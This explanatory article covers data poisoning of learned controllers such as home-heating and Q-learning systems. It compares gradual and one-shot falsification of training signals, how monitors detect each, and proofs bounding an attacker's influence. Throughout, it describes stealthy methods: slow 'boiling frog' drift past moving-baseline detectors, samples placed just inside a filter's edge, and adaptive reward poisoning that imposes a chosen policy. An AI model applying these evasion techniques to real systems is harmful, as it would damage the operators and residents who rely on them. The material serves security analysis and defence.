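# Data Poisoning of Learned Controllers: Gradual and One-Shot Falsification of Training Signals and How Each Can Be Detected

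## What learned controllers are and how their training signals can be falsified

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into the inputs that steer it. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off. In a learned controller, an algorithm derives the rule from data instead of an engineer writing it by hand. These data, called training signals, include sensor readings, records of past inputs, and rewards or costs that score how well the system did. Anyone who can falsify them can change how the controller behaves without touching its software, which security researchers call data poisoning. A one-shot attack inserts many false samples at once, while a gradual attack keeps each false signal close to the true one and continues for a long time. How much harm each attack does, and who might detect it, depends on how the controller learns.

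Home heating is a small-scale example of a learned controller at work. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues ran two learned controllers for a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, 2025). Every hour, the controller took in the indoor temperature, the heat pump's electric power use and a weather forecast, then sent the thermostat a new target temperature. Compared with a constant target temperature, one controller saved about 18% of the heating energy and the other about 21%, both with wide margins of error. Such trials are still rare. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, cites Wang and Hong's finding that only 11% of the reinforcement-learning studies they surveyed had been tried in a real building.

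### Fitting a model

Reduce the house to one room with a thermometer, a power meter and an energy-cost signal. One way to get a controller from its records is to fit a model of the room and then compute the controller from the model. The usual choice is linear:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the room's temperature at hour t, relative to its resting level, and u(t) is the heating power during that hour. A is the fraction of the difference from the resting level that remains an hour later, and B is the warming that one kilowatt of heat produces. The noise covers sunshine, open doors and sensor error. With several sensors or heaters, x and u become vectors and A and B become matrices.

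The algorithm estimates A and B by least squares, choosing the pair that minimizes the sum of [x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t)]² over all recorded hours. The quantity in brackets, called the residual, is the observed value minus the value the fitted model predicts. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a physical version of this model, with thermal resistances and a heat capacity, and their published values give A ≈ 0.80 and B ≈ 0.14. With these values, an extra degree of warmth shrinks to 0.8 of a degree after an hour, and an extra kilowatt of heat during that hour adds 0.14 of a degree.

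Suppose the controller should cut any deviation to a fifth within an hour. It applies u = −K x, so the next hour's deviation is (A − BK) x, and setting A − BK = 0.2 gives K ≈ 4.3 kilowatts per degree. Now suppose someone multiplies every entry in the power log by 3.5. Least squares returns the same A but B = 0.04, which makes K = 15. The fit looks normal because the smaller B and the larger entries cancel out, giving exactly the same predictions as the original log. But B is still 0.14 in the real room, so each hour multiplies the deviation by 0.8 − 0.14 × 15 = −1.3. A room one degree too cold is 1.3 degrees too warm an hour later, then 1.7 degrees too cold, and the swings grow until the equipment reaches its limits. Larger systems are unstable when the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that carries the state from one step to the next, exceeds 1.

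Engineers usually choose K by weighing comfort against energy, or they drop the fixed K and re-plan at every step, which is called model predictive control. The Indiana controllers planned 24 hours ahead. Some methods skip the model and compute the controller directly from the recorded data. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studied attacks on these direct methods.

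### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner observes a state at each step (the temperature, perhaps the hour and the weather), takes an action (a heating level) and receives a numerical score called a reward. Mulayim and colleagues priced electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour and, for their reinforcement learner, discomfort at $3 per degree-hour. At those prices, ignoring a charge for peak power, an hour that uses 2 kilowatt-hours and leaves the room half a degree too cold costs $1.80, so the reward is −1.80. The learner tries to maximise the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

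Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a running estimate Q(x, u) of the return that follows from taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it revises the estimate:

Q(x, u) ← Q(x, u) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) − Q(x, u) ]

Here x′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions u′ available there, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a current estimate of −12 and a best next value of −11, the true reward of −1.80 moves the estimate to −11.97. A falsified reward of −4.80 moves it to −12.27, a gap of 0.30. If the next-state values stay fixed, each later visit with a true reward removes a tenth of the remaining gap, leaving about 0.04 after twenty visits. An attacker who falsifies the reward on every visit eventually shifts the estimate by the full 3, and then by more as the altered values feed into the estimates for neighbouring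 states.

The reinforcement learner in the Indiana house tuned a thermal model together with weights for comfort and energy, instead of using this table-like update. Mulayim and colleagues themselves call the line between this kind of reinforcement learning and model predictive control blurry.

### Learning once and learning all the time

In stored-dataset learning (also called offline or batch learning), the algorithm learns once from a fixed recording. In online learning, it keeps learning while the system operates. The Indiana house had one controller of each kind. Mulayim and colleagues fitted the predictive controller's model to a month of data from 2022 and did not update it afterward. Their reinforcement learner also started from a recording, but it revised its parameters every midnight using the latest data.

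The online learner drifted without any attack, in ways its designers had trouble explaining. Its term for solar heat turned negative, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house, and most of its parameters were still changing when the month ended. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the data varied too little, and that a mismatch between the learner's temperature sensor and the thermostat's own, in a different spot, added error. Anyone trying to detect a gradual attack would have to distinguish it from this kind of drift.

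Other controllers cannot be poisoned online because they stop learning before they are deployed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that was trained on a simulated copy of a house and then run in the real one with no further learning. An intruder who falsified that house's sensor readings could mislead the controller hour by hour but could not change what it had learned.

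### Poisoning and the threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It dates the first known poisoning attack, on a program that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Falsifying signals after training is a different attack. In a case from *BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021), the attacker makes an apartment's occupancy sensors report two people too few in the living room and one too many in each of the kitchen and the bathroom, so the total stays right but the ventilation wastes energy. The ventilation rule never changes, so correct readings would restore correct behaviour at once, whereas a poisoned controller keeps misbehaving even when its readings are accurate. In online learning,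 one false reading can have both effects, because it can spoil the current action and also enter the next update.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, specify an attacker by its available actions, information and objective. Together these form the threat model, and a result about poisoning holds only under the threat model for which it was shown.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy (the learned rule). Observations, rewards and recorded actions also serve as training signals. These signals are linked. For example, a heating controller that computes its cost from the thermometer reading will compute a false cost if the temperature is false. Russo and Proutiere allow the attacker to interfere while the data are being recorded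 or to edit them afterwards. Many analyses also set a per-sample bound, which limits how much the attacker may change any single signal.

Information ranges from almost nothing to everything. The attacker that Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, analyse has the whole original dataset and knows the learning algorithm, but can alter only the rewards. NIST calls full knowledge a white-box setting and gives the reason for studying something so generous to the attacker: it tests a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack also needs a live view of the learner, because the falsification at each moment depends on the learner's current state. (NIST uses the same word for attackers who take account of the defences, which is a separate matter.)

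Attackers' objectives divide roughly into causing general damage and producing a chosen behaviour. Ma and colleagues' attacker wants the learner to adopt a specific policy with the smallest total change to the rewards. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) concerns an attacker who only wants the finished controller to make the system unstable. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, lists instability among the goals of targeted attacks, though most people would call it general damage, so a label may not mean the same thing to different authors.

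### What separates a one-shot attack from a gradual one

The distinction between one-shot and gradual attacks combines four separate properties: how many samples are false, how large each change is, when the changes arrive, and whether the same situation always gets the same change (consistent falsification). A month of hourly thermometer readings, 720 in all, is enough to show how these properties differ.

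| Falsification of the temperature log | False samples | Size of each | Timing | Consistent | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 200 invented readings, each about 5 °C off in a random direction | 200 | large | one moment | no | one-shot |
| Lower every reading by 0.3 °C | 720 | small | whole month | yes | gradual |
| Raise or lower every reading by 0.3 °C on a coin toss | 720 | small | whole month | no | gradual |
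| Raise only the 3 a.m. reading by 5 °C | 30 | large | whole month | yes | neither |
| Lower all readings from midnight to 6 a.m. by 0.3 °C in one edit | 210 | small | one moment | yes | one-shot |

The falsifications in the two gradual rows are identical in number, size and timing, but they leave quite different traces. If the model includes a constant term, lowering every reading by 0.3 °C changes only that constant, not A, B or any residual, and does little harm. The coin-toss version adds new error to the readings at the start and end of every hourly step. The predictive model in the Indiana house missed the next hour's temperature by 0.41 °C on average. If that figure is treated as a root-mean-square error, the coin-toss version would raise it to roughly 0.56 °C, an increase a careful operator could see.

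The 3 a.m. falsification is the easiest to catch by checking individual readings, and it goes undetected only if nobody checks them. With B at 0.14, a jump of 5 °C in an hour would take around 36 kilowatts of extra heat, far more than a domestic heat pump can supply.

The timing of the falsification matters mainly when the controller learns online. Least squares on a stored log weights every recorded hour equally, so the same changes produce the same fit whether the attacker made them over thirty nights or in one edit on the last. In Q-learning with a fixed learning rate, the effect of an early burst of falsified data gradually fades as honest data arrive.

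### Who can notice, and when

The learning algorithm can look for poisoning by checking its own data as it fits, for instance by discarding samples with very large residuals. A separate automatic monitor can compare new data with a reference, compute an anomaly score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The reference can be fixed, meaning a trusted record of normal behaviour that new data do not update, or it can be a moving baseline that the monitor re-estimates as data come in. With a fixed reference, the monitor would probably have raised alarms over the Indiana learner's innocent drift. A moving baseline would have followed that drift, but it could also follow an attacker who falsifies data gradually.

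People can notice discomfort that a temperature monitor would miss. The occupants of the Indiana house could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times during the reinforcement learner's month. Two of those times, the target and measured temperatures were both 18 °C, as the occupants had requested for that hour, so a monitor comparing the two would have raised no alarm. NIST notes that poisoning aimed at general damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, though the damaged model may already be in service by then.

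A detector can raise a false alarm on honest data or miss an attack. Lowering its threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms, which add up when checks are frequent. A rule that fires wrongly in 1% of hours gives about seven false alarms a month, and people learn to ignore such a device. For a controller that learns online, detection delay, the time between the first false signal and the alarm, also matters. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching an attack in any given hour, and the hours are independent, it takes 20 hours on average, by which time a learner that updates at midnight has probably absorbed some of the false data. Attacks on a stored dataset need to be caught before the controller goes into service.

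Authors call attacks "stealthy" in at least three senses. Russo and Proutiere mean that the change to the data is small ("barely perceptible"). *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) uses the word the same way for its attack on a controller for a digital replica of a test building at KTH, the Swedish technical university. Huang and Zhu mean that the false costs are consistent, so the same state, action and next state always produce the same false cost, however large. They study whether learning still converges under such an attack, and it does if the false costs are also bounded. Russo, writing alone, calls an attack stealthy when the statistics a defender would test stay normal. He shows that a small change can fail this standard, since an attack with tightly limited changes to the data still inflated the residuals enough for a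 simple test to detect it.

A consistent falsified signal can still be detected. A cost signal that triples the true energy price in every hour meets Huang and Zhu's definition, but the falsification would be obvious from the first electricity bill.

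## Proofs about how far falsified signals can move a learner

A proof can cover every attack that a threat model allows, not just those tried in an experiment, but only for learners simple enough to analyse. The proofs here concern learners that average their data and learners that estimate a value for each state and action. For gradual attacks, the main question is whether the effect of many small changes grows without limit or levels off.

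### An averaging learner with a filter

Suppose a learner estimates a single number, such as how much warming a kilowatt of heat produces, by averaging its samples, and starts with 1,000 clean ones. The clean mean is 0, and distances are in standard deviations (sd) of the clean data. An attacker wants to move the learner's mean to 1 sd.

If the learner accepts everything, 100 false samples at 11 sd move its mean from 0 to 1 sd, because 100 × 11 / 1,100 = 1. A single sample at 1,001 sd would have the same effect. A filter that rejects any sample more than 3 sd from the learner's current mean would reject all 100 samples and keep the mean at 0. The operator would also get a warning, since normally distributed clean data would cause only about one rejection in 370 samples.

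A gradual attacker places each false sample just inside the filter's edge, 3 sd above the current mean. The first one moves the mean by 3/1,001 sd. The filter moves with the mean, so the next false sample can lie slightly further out. After k false samples, with no clean data arriving in between, the mean has moved by

3/1,001 + 3/1,002 + … + 3/(1,000 + k) ≈ 3 ln(1 + k/1000)

Setting this equal to 1 gives k ≈ 396. The gradual attacker needs about four times as many false samples as the one-shot attacker, but the filter rejects none of them.

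The filter misses them because it checks one sample at a time. A plot of the data would show hundreds of readings bunched at the upper edge, where about two of a thousand clean readings would fall. The attacker can make the bunching less obvious by staying closer to the mean, but this takes more samples: 649 if each lies 2 sd above the current mean, and 1,718 if each lies 1 sd above it. These figures assume the filter's width stays fixed. If the learner also re-estimates the sd, samples at the edge widen the filter and speed up the attack.

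Clean data that arrive during the attack pull the mean back. If false samples make up 10% of the stream and the mean has already moved by m sd, each false sample pulls it up in proportion to 3, and each clean one pulls it down, on average, in proportion to m. These balance when 0.1 × 3 = 0.9 × m, so the shift levels off at about 0.33 sd, however long the attack lasts. To reach 1 sd, the attacker would need to supply more than a quarter of all the data.

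### Memory and the attacker's share

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved general versions of these results. They studied a detector that raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a radius r from the centre of its past data. The centre updates as data arrive, so it is a moving baseline. The attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add points but not edit old ones. The attacker tries to drag the centre towards a malicious point until the detector accepts that point. Progress is measured as D, the distance the centre has moved towards the malicious point divided by r. In the example above, r is 3 sd, so a shift of 1 sd is D = 1/3.

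If the detector remembers everything, i false points added to n initial ones give

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. The effort grows exponentially with the distance, because each new point counts for less in a growing average. Nelson and Joseph first obtained a result of this kind in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov gave a new proof.

If the detector has a fixed memory, so that each new point always enters with weight 1/n, the best attack achieves D = i/n, and the number of false samples needed grows only in proportion to the distance. A shift of 1 sd then takes 334 false samples, against 396 with unlimited memory, but a shift of 10 sd takes 3,334, against about 27,000.

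A learner needs a limited memory to follow genuine changes, such as the seasons or wear in a heat pump, but a limited memory also makes it easier to poison. Kloft and Laskov reached the same conclusion for memories that drop a random point or the oldest point whenever a new one arrives. They also tried dropping the point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data diverse. In simulations with 100 stored points, the attack still progressed linearly, and it went faster when the data had more dimensions.

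Their protective result concerns an attacker who controls a share ν of the incoming data. If the detector has a fixed memory and always accepts clean points, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii, which for ν = 0.1 is the 0.33 sd found above. The theorem limits the average over many runs, and a single run can go further, although Kloft and Laskov (2012), the journal version of the same work, describes the result as a strict upper bound on the attacker's gain. The excess is small when the memory is long. For n = 1,000 and ν = 0.1, their variance formula allows a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.075 sd around the 0.33 sd.

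The assumption that the detector accepts every clean point becomes less accurate as the attack succeeds. As the centre moves, more clean points on the far side fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects the data that would pull the centre back. In the averaging example, a shift of 1 sd raises the share of clean points that the filter rejects from 0.27% to about 2.3%.

Kloft and Laskov turned this side effect into a defence. If the false-alarm rate passes a limit α, the detector reloads a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. They proved that the expected shift then cannot exceed

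(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 0.1 and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.35 sd in the example, barely more than before.

The defence depends on measuring a small rejection rate accurately. At the 0.5% limit, 1,000 clean samples would produce about five rejections instead of the usual three, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes roughly 7,000 samples. A busy web server collects that many quickly, but a thermometer read hourly needs more than nine months.

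### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov checked the theory on 2,950 real web requests recorded at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and on 69 attack samples from 20 classes that they generated with a penetration-testing tool. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains and set the detector's radius so that about 0.1% of honest requests would raise an alarm.

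In the first experiment, the attacker fully controlled the incoming data. The detector had learned from 250 requests and dropped the nearest stored point at each update. Every attack eventually got through, and none required replacing more than 35% of the number of points the detector started with. The attacks progressed linearly, at about half the speed predicted for a simple fixed-weight average.

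They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control. It ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% for the 20 classes, which lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. They simulated the whole attack for the most distant class, a web-server exploit. It failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, consistent with the predicted 15.2%.

These shares are low because the malicious requests already looked similar to normal ones. The shares also depend on steady honest traffic, and a controller with one temperature sensor may have none. An attacker who takes over that sensor controls all of its readings, so ν = 1 and the cap disappears. The speed of the shift then depends only on the learner's memory, as in the 396-sample calculation. Researchers on network traffic call this slow drift a "boiling frog" attack.

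### Consistent falsification of costs

The 3 sd filter compares each sample with the learner's own estimate, which the attacker is moving. If instead each false sample must be within 0.3 sd of the true one, the mean cannot move by more than 0.3 sd, even if the attacker falsifies every sample for years. Most of the proofs about rewards limit how far each sample can be from its true value in this way.

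Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied Q-learning with costs, where the learner seeks the lowest total cost instead of the highest total reward. If the falsification is consistent and bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, learning still converges, but to the correct values for the problem that the false costs describe.

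They also bounded the distance between the two solutions. Write Q* for the correct table of values and Q̃* for the poisoned one, c and c̃ for the true and false costs, and γ for the discount factor. Measure the distance between two tables by their largest difference in any entry. Each entry of Q* equals an immediate cost plus γ times an average of later values. Falsification therefore changes an entry directly by at most ‖c̃ − c‖ and, through the later values, by at most γ‖Q̃* − Q*‖. This gives ‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ + γ‖Q̃* − Q*‖, and rearranging gives

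‖Q̃* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖c̃ − c‖ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, changing every cost by 0.1 can shift the learned values by up to 1. This limit does not depend on how long the attack lasts, so the effect of a consistent gradual attack levels off instead of accumulating.

A small change in the values can still cause a large change in behaviour. If two heating levels have values of −12.00 and −12.01, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order. To find how much an attacker must falsify the costs to produce a particular policy, Huang and Zhu calculated the distance from the correct table to the nearest table under which the learner would choose that policy. Multiplying this distance by 1 − γ gives the radius of what they call the robust region. If the false costs stay within that radius of the true ones, the learner cannot end up with the attacker's policy.

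In their example, a hydroelectric reservoir has three water levels and a valve that is either open or shut. The discount factor is 0.8, and negative costs represent income from electricity. The attacker wants the valve to stay shut when the reservoir is full, so that it overflows. In the correct table, shutting the valve at the full level has a value of 8.71 and opening it has a value of −26.61. To make shutting look better, the attacker must close this gap of 35.32, which requires shifting at least one of the two values by 17.66 or more. The robust region therefore has a radius of (1 − 0.8) × 17.66 = 3.53. If no cost changes by more than that, the attacker cannot make the learner adopt the overflow policy.

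The example also shows that a false cost at one water level can change what the learner does at another. If a full reservoir appears very expensive, the learner may open the valve even when the water is low, to keep the level from rising. Huang and Zhu gave conditions under which an attacker who can falsify costs in only a few states can still make the learner adopt a chosen policy, whatever the true costs are elsewhere. In their reservoir, falsifying the costs at the full level alone was enough to produce one such policy.

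### Thresholds for falsified rewards

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that the attacker falsify consistently. The attacker can watch the learner's table and change each reward by up to a bound Δ.

The protective proof compares the poisoned learner with two imaginary learners that take exactly the same actions. One always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the other always receives the true reward minus Δ. At every step, the poisoned learner's values lie between theirs. The imaginary learners converge to the correct values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ), so the poisoned learner's values must eventually stay inside that band whatever the attacker does, though they may never converge.

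Suppose γ = 0.9 and the best action in some state is worth 1 more than the action the attacker wants. At Δ = 0.05, the band extends 0.5 in each direction, just enough for the two values to meet. If the attacker's changes stay below 0.05 per step, the attack must fail in the long run. The general threshold is (1 − γ)/2 times the gap. Huang and Zhu's robust region gives the same threshold when measured by the largest single change (3.53 in the reservoir). Zhang and colleagues' result therefore extends that limit to attackers who change their falsification as the learner learns.

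An attacker can construct a successful attack by working backwards from the desired result. The attacker raises the value of the wanted action by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers the values of its rivals by the same amount, and computes the rewards that would produce these values. None of those rewards differs from the true one by more than Δ. The wanted action then has the highest value if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the original gap, which requires Δ above 0.95 in the example. To change the action in several states, 2Δ/(1 + γ) must exceed the largest gap among them.

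Between 0.05 and 0.95, neither theorem settles the outcome. For consistent falsification, the exact threshold in any particular problem can be found by optimising over all possible false rewards. For the reservoir, this can be done by hand. If the valve stays shut once the reservoir is full, the reservoir stays full and each step costs 30, for a discounted total of 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150. The best policy has a total of −26.6. Changing every cost by at most Δ moves each total by at most 5Δ, so the attacker needs 10Δ ≥ 176.6, or Δ of about 17.7. False costs just beyond that do produce the overflow policy. The theorems place the threshold only between 3.53 and 31.8.

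These limits assume an attacker who cannot make larger changes. A learner usually cannot enforce this restriction, because it has no access to the true reward. Checking the reward would require an independent source, such as a second electricity meter.

### Why watching the learner makes an attack faster

The attack that starts from the desired table is non-adaptive, meaning the false reward depends only on the state and action. It works but can be very slow, because the attacker has to wait for the learner to visit the states that matter. Zhang and colleagues bounded the waiting time using the number of steps the learner needs to try every action in every state. With ordinary random exploration, this number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

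The running example is a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. The reward is -0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is always to move right. The attacker wants the learner to keep walking into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end but still move right everywhere else, which makes the left-hand end hard to reach. The learner picks a random action 10% of the time, so it steps left only one time in twenty. Each episode starts next to the goal and ends when the learner reaches it.

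Solving Zhang and colleagues' equations for the expected waiting time gives 20 steps to get one position to the left of the start, 420 to get two, and 8,040 to get three, which is the left-hand end. If the row had one more position, reaching the end would take about 153,000 steps.

The adaptive attack avoids the wait by leading the learner to the states where the attacker wants particular actions. It handles these states one at a time, beginning with the one furthest from the start. The attacker first rewards moves toward that state, then rewards the wanted action once the learner arrives, and then turns to the next state without undoing what the learner has learned. At each step the attacker checks the table and chooses a false reward just large enough to make the current action rank above or below its rivals after the update.

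Zhang and colleagues proved that, in grid-like environments where the attacker has few target states, the number of steps an attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states. Having few target states matters because, with two actions and 10% exploration, each additional one multiplies part of their bound by 20.

The adaptive attack also needs larger changes to the rewards. The learning rate α scales down each reward, so closing a remaining gap of 1 in one update requires changing the reward by 1/α, which is about 1.1 when α = 0.9 and 10 when α = 0.1. The polynomial bound holds only if the per-sample limit Δ is large enough never to restrict the attacker. In simulations of the five-position row, Zhang and colleagues found that this required Δ = 1, about eight times the 0.132 at which the non-adaptive attack has a guarantee.

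They ran each attack 1,000 times for 100,000 steps and counted the steps on which the learner's table did not yet match the target.

| Attack on the five-position row | Largest change per step | Average steps off target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive, from the proof | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive, from the proof | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved by a second learning algorithm | 1 | 13 |

The 9,430 steps are close to the 8,040 that the learner needs just to reach the left-hand end. The attackers in the first two rows differ in the size of their changes as well as in adaptivity, since the adaptive attacker could make changes five times as large. But larger changes helped non-adaptive attacks only a little, so size cannot explain most of the difference between the rows.

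At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks, which watch the learner, lost their advantage over non-adaptive ones. All the attacks still succeeded within the 100,000 steps, although 0.1 is below both thresholds that guarantee success. At Δ = 2, the number of steps off target grew exponentially with row length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones.

An attacker trying to avoid detection faces a trade-off between the number of false rewards and their size. The adaptive attack uses far fewer false rewards, but each one can be as large as the reward for reaching the goal. The non-adaptive attack can use changes of 0.2 but must sustain them for thousands of steps.

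### What happens when the falsification stops

Huang and Zhu's convergence result also shows that, in theory, poisoning of this kind does no permanent damage. Q-learning converges from any starting table to the solution of the problem defined by the rewards it is currently receiving. If the attacker stops, the table therefore moves back towards the correct values, provided that the learner keeps updating and keeps trying every action.

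Recovery can be very slow. Suppose a problem has one state and one action, a discount factor of 0.9, and a value that an attacker has pushed too high. Each update from an unfalsified signal corrects part of the error, but it also relies on the learner's own estimate of future value, which is wrong too. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks by 1% per visit and halves in about 69 visits. If the later values were already correct, it would shrink by 10% per visit.

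The convergence theorems require a learning rate that shrinks over time. Suppose the rate is 1/n on the nth visit and the attack covered the first 1,000 visits. After N visits in all, about (1,000/N)^0.1 of the error remains, so halving it takes N = 1,000 × 2^10, or roughly a million visits. A learner with a shrinking rate is therefore hard to poison late in its life, but the effects of early poisoning last a very long time. A learner with a fixed rate recovers from early poisoning faster but is easier to poison late, as is the averaging learner with fixed memory.

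A learner also recovers faster from overrating an action than from underrating one. It keeps choosing an overrated action and soon observes the true reward. It tries an underrated action only when exploring at random, which happens on one visit in twenty with two actions and 10% exploration. If exploration has ended, the learner may keep choosing the worse action indefinitely.

### Rewards with a known range

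Many reward signals have natural limits. For example, a heating cost cannot be negative, and the size of the heat pump limits how high it can go. A learner that knows the range can reject anything outside it, so an attacker has to stay within it. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much protection this gives when all rewards, true and false, lie between 0 and 1.

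They considered an attacker who limits the total amount of falsification by leaving the reward alone whenever the learner takes the wanted action. A successfully poisoned learner takes that action almost all the time, so an attacker who had to falsify its rewards would have to keep doing so forever.

Under these rules, they proved that there are some policies the attacker cannot make the learner adopt. Suppose, in a two-step example, that the wanted first action earns 0.1. It then leads nine times in ten to a poor state, where the wanted action earns 0.1, and one time in ten to a good state, where it earns 0.9. The average total is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.28. Another first action always leads to the good state. The attacker can reduce that action's immediate reward to 0, but the learner still collects 0.9 at the second step, which is more than 0.28. If the range of rewards were unlimited, the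 attacker could report −1 for the first step, which would reduce the total for the unwanted route to −0.1.

Rangi and colleagues also proved that swapping the learner's actions without changing the rewards fails for some policies, but that doing both always works. Whenever the learner deviates from the policy the attacker wants, the attacker substitutes that policy's action and reports a reward of 0. The learner then reaches the same next state as if it had followed the policy, but with a lower reward, so deviating always looks worse.

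The attacker can do this without knowing the environment. Against any learner with near-optimal performance, the total falsification over T episodes grows roughly as √T, and Rangi and colleagues showed that in general no attack can succeed with slower growth. If rewards are unbounded, falsifying them alone is enough and takes a similar amount of falsification.

An attack is hard to detect when its total falsification grows only as √T. Over a million episodes, that total is on the order of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms, and most of it occurs early. Later, almost every recorded reward is true because the learner is already doing what the attacker wants. An auditor who compared a random sample of recent records with an independent meter would probably find nothing wrong. Checking the rewards for rarely chosen actions would be more likely to reveal the attack.

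### When actions share features

A table treats each state and action separately, so falsifying one reward has no direct effect on the others. In larger problems, states and actions usually share features. In a linear Markov decision process, the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in these features. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that determines whether an attacker can impose a given policy in such a process.

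A problem is attackable if, for every learner whose average performance approaches the optimum, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total falsification divided by the number of episodes also shrinks to zero. The test is to find alternative reward weights under which the target policy's action beats every other action by a margin ε in every state the policy visits. These weights must leave the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged and stay within a fixed size. Standard convex optimisation software can find the largest possible ε, and the problem is attackable exactly when that ε is above zero.

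Shared features can protect a learner, as in a one-step choice between heating levels 0, 1 and 2 where the learner assumes that the reward is a straight line in the level. An attacker who wants the learner to choose level 2 can tilt the line upwards while keeping its value at level 2 the same. An attacker who wants level 1 would need a line that is higher in the middle than at both ends. No such line exists, so the largest ε is 0 and the attack fails. Even if the attacker reports a peak at level 1, the learner will still fit a straight line.

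If ε is above zero, the attack works against every learner of the kind described. If it is not, the proof shows only that one standard algorithm, a form of optimistic least-squares learning, resists every attack that changes the rewards little in total. Other learners might still be vulnerable. The protection also depends on the features being able to represent the true reward. A learner restricted to straight lines could not learn a peak in the middle even if the true reward had one.

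Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the prediction on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving a car up a hill and making a two-legged robot run. None of these tasks is linear, so they trained a neural network to find features that made each one approximately linear. Different training runs gave different features, so the test could predict that an attack would succeed on one version of a task and fail on another. They collected 100 versions with each prediction and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour in 97% to 100% of the versions where the test predicted success, and the attack failed in 88% to 93% of those where it predicted failure.

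In the second result, about one attack in ten succeeded against a version that the test had classified as safe. Since the classification depends on the features, it describes a particular representation of the pendulum more than the pendulum itself, and the researchers say it may guarantee nothing about the original task. An operator could use the test to compare possible feature sets before deployment.

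### Which assumptions the results depend on

Most of these proofs assume a white-box attacker, who sees everything. This assumption strengthens results that limit the attacker, because if changes below 0.05 must fail for a white-box attacker, they also fail for one who sees less. It could also make the danger look larger than it is in results that show an attack working.

The adaptive attack needs the learner's current table, but an attacker may be able to get it without breaking into the learner. Q-learning updates follow a fixed formula, so anyone who knows the starting table and the learning rate, and sees every state, action and reward, can calculate the same table. Rangi and colleagues' combined attack needs only the ability to intercept actions and rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack that requires no knowledge of the environment, but its guarantee requires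 more conditions, and its bound on attack cost grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

The table matters more, because both the 1/(1 − γ) limit and the band around the correct values depend on the learner storing a separate value for each state and action. In a neural network, one false reward also changes the estimates for other states, and Q-learning with a network has no general guarantee of converging even on honest data. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that had already learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and was still training. An adaptive attacker damaged its performance much faster than one who subtracted 1.1 from every reward. They had frozen all but the last layer to make the attack easier to compute, so the experiment shows that the approach carries over to a network but gives no limit on the damage.

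Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the row of positions used a fixed learning rate of 0.9, although their theorems require a shrinking one. The lower threshold still holds there, because the comparison with the two imaginary learners works for any learning rate up to 1, and those learners also converge at a fixed rate when moves and rewards involve no chance. In a house, where the weather and the occupants add noise, a fixed rate would keep the values fluctuating, and an attack slightly below the threshold could occasionally succeed.

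The limits on reward attacks also require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. They apply to what the learner eventually learns and do not bound how long that takes. Suppose a heating controller distinguishes 20 temperatures, 24 hours of the day and 3 heating levels. Its table has 1,440 entries, but it makes only 720 hourly decisions in a month. After a month it cannot have tried every entry even once, so the 0.05 threshold would not yet protect it.

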